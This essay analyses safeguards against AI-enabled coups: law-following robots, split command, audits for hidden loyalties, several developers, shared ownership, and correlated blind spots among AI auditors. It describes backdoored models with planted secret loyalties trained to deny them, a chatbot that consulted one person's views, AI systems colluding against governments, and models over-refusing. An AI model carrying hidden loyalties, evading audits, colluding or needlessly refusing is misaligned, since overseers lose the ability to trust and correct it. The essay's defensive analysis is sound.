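Plotters usually claim to be acting legally, and courts may not rule on that claim in time. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The 190 members who reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and he lifted it within hours. The Constitutional Court ruled that he had violated the constitution, but not until the following April. Fisher wants government AI to accept the courts' interpretation of the Constitution, but robots outside the assembly that night would have had no ruling to follow. Designers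 could tell robots not to use force while an order's legality is in dispute. That would have worked in Seoul, but it might leave a parliament undefended against an armed mob.

Some AI companies have adopted parts of this idea. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models, which asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have always needed. It also absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its armed forces or its economy. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that the duty to refuse applies even to requests from Anthropic. But the absolute ban covers only flagrant cases, and it doesn't require Claude to stop anyone else.

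OpenAI is warier of letting models judge which instructions to obey. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to make that choice based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. This worry is reasonable for a company with so many users. Requiring models to follow the law would partly address it, because legislators and courts would make most of the decisions.

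Both companies can rewrite their rules. Lawfare objects that a real constitution protects the people ruled by limiting the ruler's power, which Anthropic's document does not set out to do. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* replies in effect that it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, since it is at best a second draft and will contain mistakes. Both points are right, so for now the protection depends on the company continuing to want it.

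### Splitting command of military machines

Forethought recommends that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials, as they do now, or need approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a judge able to veto them.

Dividing the robots among commanders is a weaker safeguard than requiring joint approval. Suppose a country has 500,000 military robots and puts five generals in charge of 100,000 each. A few battalions can be enough for a coup, so each general would have enough robots to try one. The division helps only if the other four would send theirs to stop him. If every order to use force required three of the five generals to agree, a plotter would first have to win over two colleagues.

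Joint approval makes an army more vulnerable, because an enemy could paralyse it by killing the people who approve its orders or jamming their communications. A country could reduce this risk by requiring joint approval only for force used at home, where a few hours' delay usually matters less. The robots would then need a reliable way to detect their location, and a general might have a reason to falsify it to avoid joint approval.

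Fisher would also split power between branches of government. Congress would get AI as strong as the president's and the same total compute. Its agents could read everything the executive's agents wrote, and Congress could quickly suspend payments for the executive's compute if it found abuses. Oversight would be much faster than it is with today's hearings. But suspending payments would do little to constrain an executive that already owns its chips and generators, and a Congress controlled by the president's own party might choose not to look for abuses.

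### Looking for hidden loyalties

Lawful orders and split command would not help if the robots secretly served someone else. Forethought therefore recommends an alignment audit, which investigates whether a model has hidden objectives. Auditors would study the model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the code and records from its training. Different teams would control different stages of development. The developer would also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so that anyone could later tell whether the weights had changed.

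To test audit methods, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 worrying behaviours planted in it, such as secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to confess when asked directly. The models are useful for practice, but the auditors of a real model would not know whether there was anything to find.

According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already give open-weight models simple secret loyalties that escape audits based only on the models' answers. The paper also mentions a widely used model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. This was probably xAI's Grok 4, which displayed its searches, so users noticed in July 2025 that it was looking up Elon Musk's opinions. A model with a deliberately hidden loyalty would be much harder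 to catch.

Who employs the auditors also matters. The Foundation for American Innovation expects the US executive branch to look hard for models that favour a company or a foreign state, but not for models that favour the executive itself. Every body now able to evaluate the leading models belongs to that branch. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* suggests giving Congress its own experts again, as it had in the Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until Congress stopped funding the office in 1995.

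Fisher proposes AI auditors that forget everything if they find nothing wrong, so that companies don't have to fear losing trade secrets. To establish that the auditors can be trusted, he suggests a "trust relay", in which people verify the first AI auditors, those auditors verify the next generation, and so on. People would have to start the relay while they still do enough of the work of building AI to know what went into it.

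### Several developers and compulsory sharing

An army that bought its AI from several independent developers would be harder to corrupt through one of them. Forethought also wants capabilities shared widely enough that no small group has sole access to the strongest AI, and it advises against a single national AI project unless other dangers require one. Competition currently provides some of this protection. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) judged in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another. But a lead of a few months might mean a much larger gap in capability if AI started to speed up its own development.

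Buterin wants governments to force knowledge to spread when it no longer spreads on its own. One of his precedents is the European Union's rule that phones must charge through a standard USB-C port. He also suggests taxing more proprietary products at higher rates and protecting people who make products compatible with a company's without getting its permission.

The equivalent for robots would be compulsory interoperability, which would require every robot to accept software from other suppliers. A maker could then no longer permanently disable a household's robot by ending its service. Interoperability would not constrain a ruler who already controlled all the suppliers.

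The last group of designs spreads ownership through universal basic capital or shares of compute. Fisher's version is a "computational birthright" that nobody could sell, just as nobody can sell themselves into slavery.

| Design | If people copy the software? | If it runs remotely? | Against unlimited agents? | Who could switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing unlawful orders | Copies refuse too, unless someone retrains them | Holds if the host runs the approved model | Holds if nearly all capable agents refuse | The developer, or anyone who can retrain the weights |
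| Split command | Holds if every copy checks for approvals | Fails if the host can bypass the approvals | Covers the army's machines, but not agents outside it | A leader who replaces the approvers or buys other robots |
| Loyalty audits | One audit covers all identical copies | Auditors must see what the host really runs | Harder if agents keep changing | Whoever controls the auditors' access |
| Several developers | Each can copy its own model freely | Customers can move to another host | Rivals have many agents too | A government that merges or seizes the companies |
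| Compulsory interoperability | Owners can install a different model | Helps if owners can also change hosts | No effect on numbers | Lawmakers, or makers that obey only on paper |
| Shared ownership of robots | Weak if one developer controls the models | Weak if the host can disable them | Weak if agents can replace robots | Whoever can seize the robots or cancel the shares |
| Shared compute | Holds, because copies need chips | Weak if one company hosts everyone's share | Limits how many agents anyone can run | The host, or a government that seizes the chips |

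Each of these designs has someone who could switch it off. Combining them would help if different people controlled each one. For example, a developer who removed a model's duty to refuse would still have to get past congressional auditors and the generals who must approve its orders.

### Who would write the rules?

The people in the last column already have power and would have a large say in any design. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of its safeguards, but replies that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract alone and that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy chance. It adds that powerful people do not know which of them would win, so they all have some reason to want protection.

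Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has already put the contract argument to a hard test. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to sign a Pentagon contract without a promise that its technology would not power autonomous killer robots or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a threat to its supply chain, which would have forced firms such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia to cut business ties, and Anthropic sued. An undersecretary of defence complained that the Pentagon depended on a provider that wanted to insert its "policy preferences" into operations. Asterisk calls the Pentagon's treatment of the company retaliation. The government couldn't change the terms by itself, but it could threaten Anthropic with heavy business losses for insisting on them.

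A government could also use a model that needs no contract. Rozenshtein describes how the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. Meta could not have refused access, because anyone can download Llama.

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), the writer nonplus estimates that if AI far more capable than people arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want, there is a roughly 23% risk that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain control of humanity's future. Most of that risk involves a head of government, and one of the two largest routes is a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%. These numbers are largely gut estimates, but the possibility of such an alliance is a real weakness in designs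 that count on companies and governments to restrain each other.

Companies and the US government have so far agreed to little that would bind either of them. In its new principles, OpenAI opposes the concentration of power in a few companies, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). On 29 September 2026, executives from the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to punish anyone, according to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026).

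Politicians sometimes accept real limits when they expect to lose office. Mexico's ruling party strengthened the Supreme Court in 1994, six years before it lost the presidency for the first time in seven decades. But this motive exists only while nobody is confident of winning, so a leader who expected AI to keep him in power for good would lack it.

Asterisk recommends laws that would still work under a hostile president, including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. This bipartisan bill would protect employees who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken. If the Labor Department did not rule on a retaliation complaint within 180 days, the employee could take it to federal court. A hostile department could still rush out a bad decision before the deadline, but it could not delay the case indefinitely.

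### Justified disobedience

Machines that always followed the law could also make bad laws worse. Rozenshtein argues that legislators set harsh penalties expecting police and prosecutors to overlook most small offences. Suppose a city fines speeding drivers $200 and catches one in 50, so that speeding costs a driver $4 each time, on average. If cameras catch everyone, the average cost rises to $200, although nobody has changed the law. The city would have to cut the fine to $4 to keep the average punishment the same.

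People sometimes ought to break rules as well. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, reported a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, although he could not be sure and had been instructed to pass it on. Fisher worries that an obedient AI would not do the same. In the United States in the 1850s, people who sheltered runaway slaves broke federal law, and a law-following robot would not have helped them. Today's chatbots already have a mild form of this problem. *Blind Refusal* (2026) documents language models refusing to help users get round rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate.

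One reply is that refusing to break a law is different from enforcing it. A household robot might decline to forge a runaway's papers and still not tell the police about the person hiding in the attic. Lawmakers could also set stricter rules for government robots than for private ones, since the main purpose is to restrain rulers. A police robot would need clear legal authority to use force, while a citizen's robot would refuse only serious crimes.

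This still leaves unjust laws that the government's own robots would enforce perfectly. It may therefore be worth keeping enforcement somewhat inefficient, for example by requiring a human officer to approve each arrest. Rozenshtein warns that such approvals can become a rubber stamp, but an officer who can say no is still some protection. Being able to change bad laws quickly also becomes more important as machines get better at enforcing them.

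### Sharing power with criminals and terrorists

Spreading powerful AI would also spread the ability to do harm. Forethought's answer is to decide separately for each capability:

- Several government bodies should oversee military AI, but the public should not have it.
- People who defend critical systems should get advanced hacking tools first, while others watch how they use them.
- Employees and auditors should have access to AI that can do AI research, so that nobody can create a secret loyalty that the others are unable to detect.
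- Most people should have AI that gives strategic advice, because it is usually harmless and an exclusive supply would help a plotter.

Forethought calls the risk of a coup very high if only one person or group has a dangerous capability. Sharing it with a limited number of trusted bodies lowers that risk without giving it to terrorists. Fisher similarly wants open-source AI to be good enough to help citizens hold their own against their government, but too weak to design weapons of mass destruction.

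This is a sensible balance, but it leaves ordinary people relying on the trusted bodies. Five agencies whose heads all owed their jobs to the president would provide little protection. Including opposition politicians, courts and allied governments would make collusion harder, but it would also give spies more places from which to steal the model.

### Systems that fail in the same way

Fisher wants several independently built AIs to audit one another, so that a hidden loyalty would go undetected only if all of them missed it. If each auditor misses a loyalty 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, four auditors would all miss it less than 1% of the time.

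But they may share a blind spot. If *c* is the chance that a loyalty falls into a blind spot common to all the auditors, and each of *k* auditors otherwise misses it with probability *m*, then the chance that all of them miss it is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ᵏ

With *c* at 10%, *m* at 30% and four auditors, this is about 10.7%. A hundred more auditors would not bring it below 10%.

Cotra notes that developers train their systems in broadly similar ways, which is a reason to expect shared blind spots. Worse, she says, if the AI systems running the American and Chinese armies both had goals their makers did not intend, they might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed.

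Developers could try to reduce *c* by using different training data and methods, and researchers could estimate it by testing auditors on planted behaviours like those in AuditBench. If the same planted loyalty fooled every auditor, adding another similar auditor would not help. But these tests would measure only the blind spots that researchers had thought to test, and they would not detect AI auditors that chose to cooperate. Human auditors and simple physical safeguards, such as a power switch, are useful partly because they fail for different reasons than AI auditors do.

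### Courts and elections

A sceptic might conclude that countries should worry less about machines and more about ordinary politics. Rozenshtein lists many conventional remedies. Congress could require its approval before the executive uses very capable AI, or make emergency declarations expire after 30 or 60 days. Courts could demand that the government explain decisions made by algorithms. He acknowledges that a president can veto new limits and classify the systems they are meant to cover.

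South Korea's experience partly supports the sceptic. An elected assembly ended martial law and a court removed the president, without any special technology. But the court credited the assembly's quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Robots that promptly obeyed the president might have cleared the building before anyone could vote. If they had put the law first instead, they could have protected the assembly, but they would have needed an assembly and a court to tell them what the law was.

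In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat AI systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside people, the state and companies, and propose checks and balances among the four. They acknowledge that their design assumes a liberal democracy. Most of the designs in the table also assume one, since they need independent courts or a real opposition to set them up and keep them working.

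Robots that follow the law would be least useful against a leader who takes power by changing the law. After winning two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, Viktor Orbán's party gave Hungary a new constitution, enlarged its constitutional court and redrew its electoral districts, mostly by legal means. Law-following robots would have enforced the new laws too.
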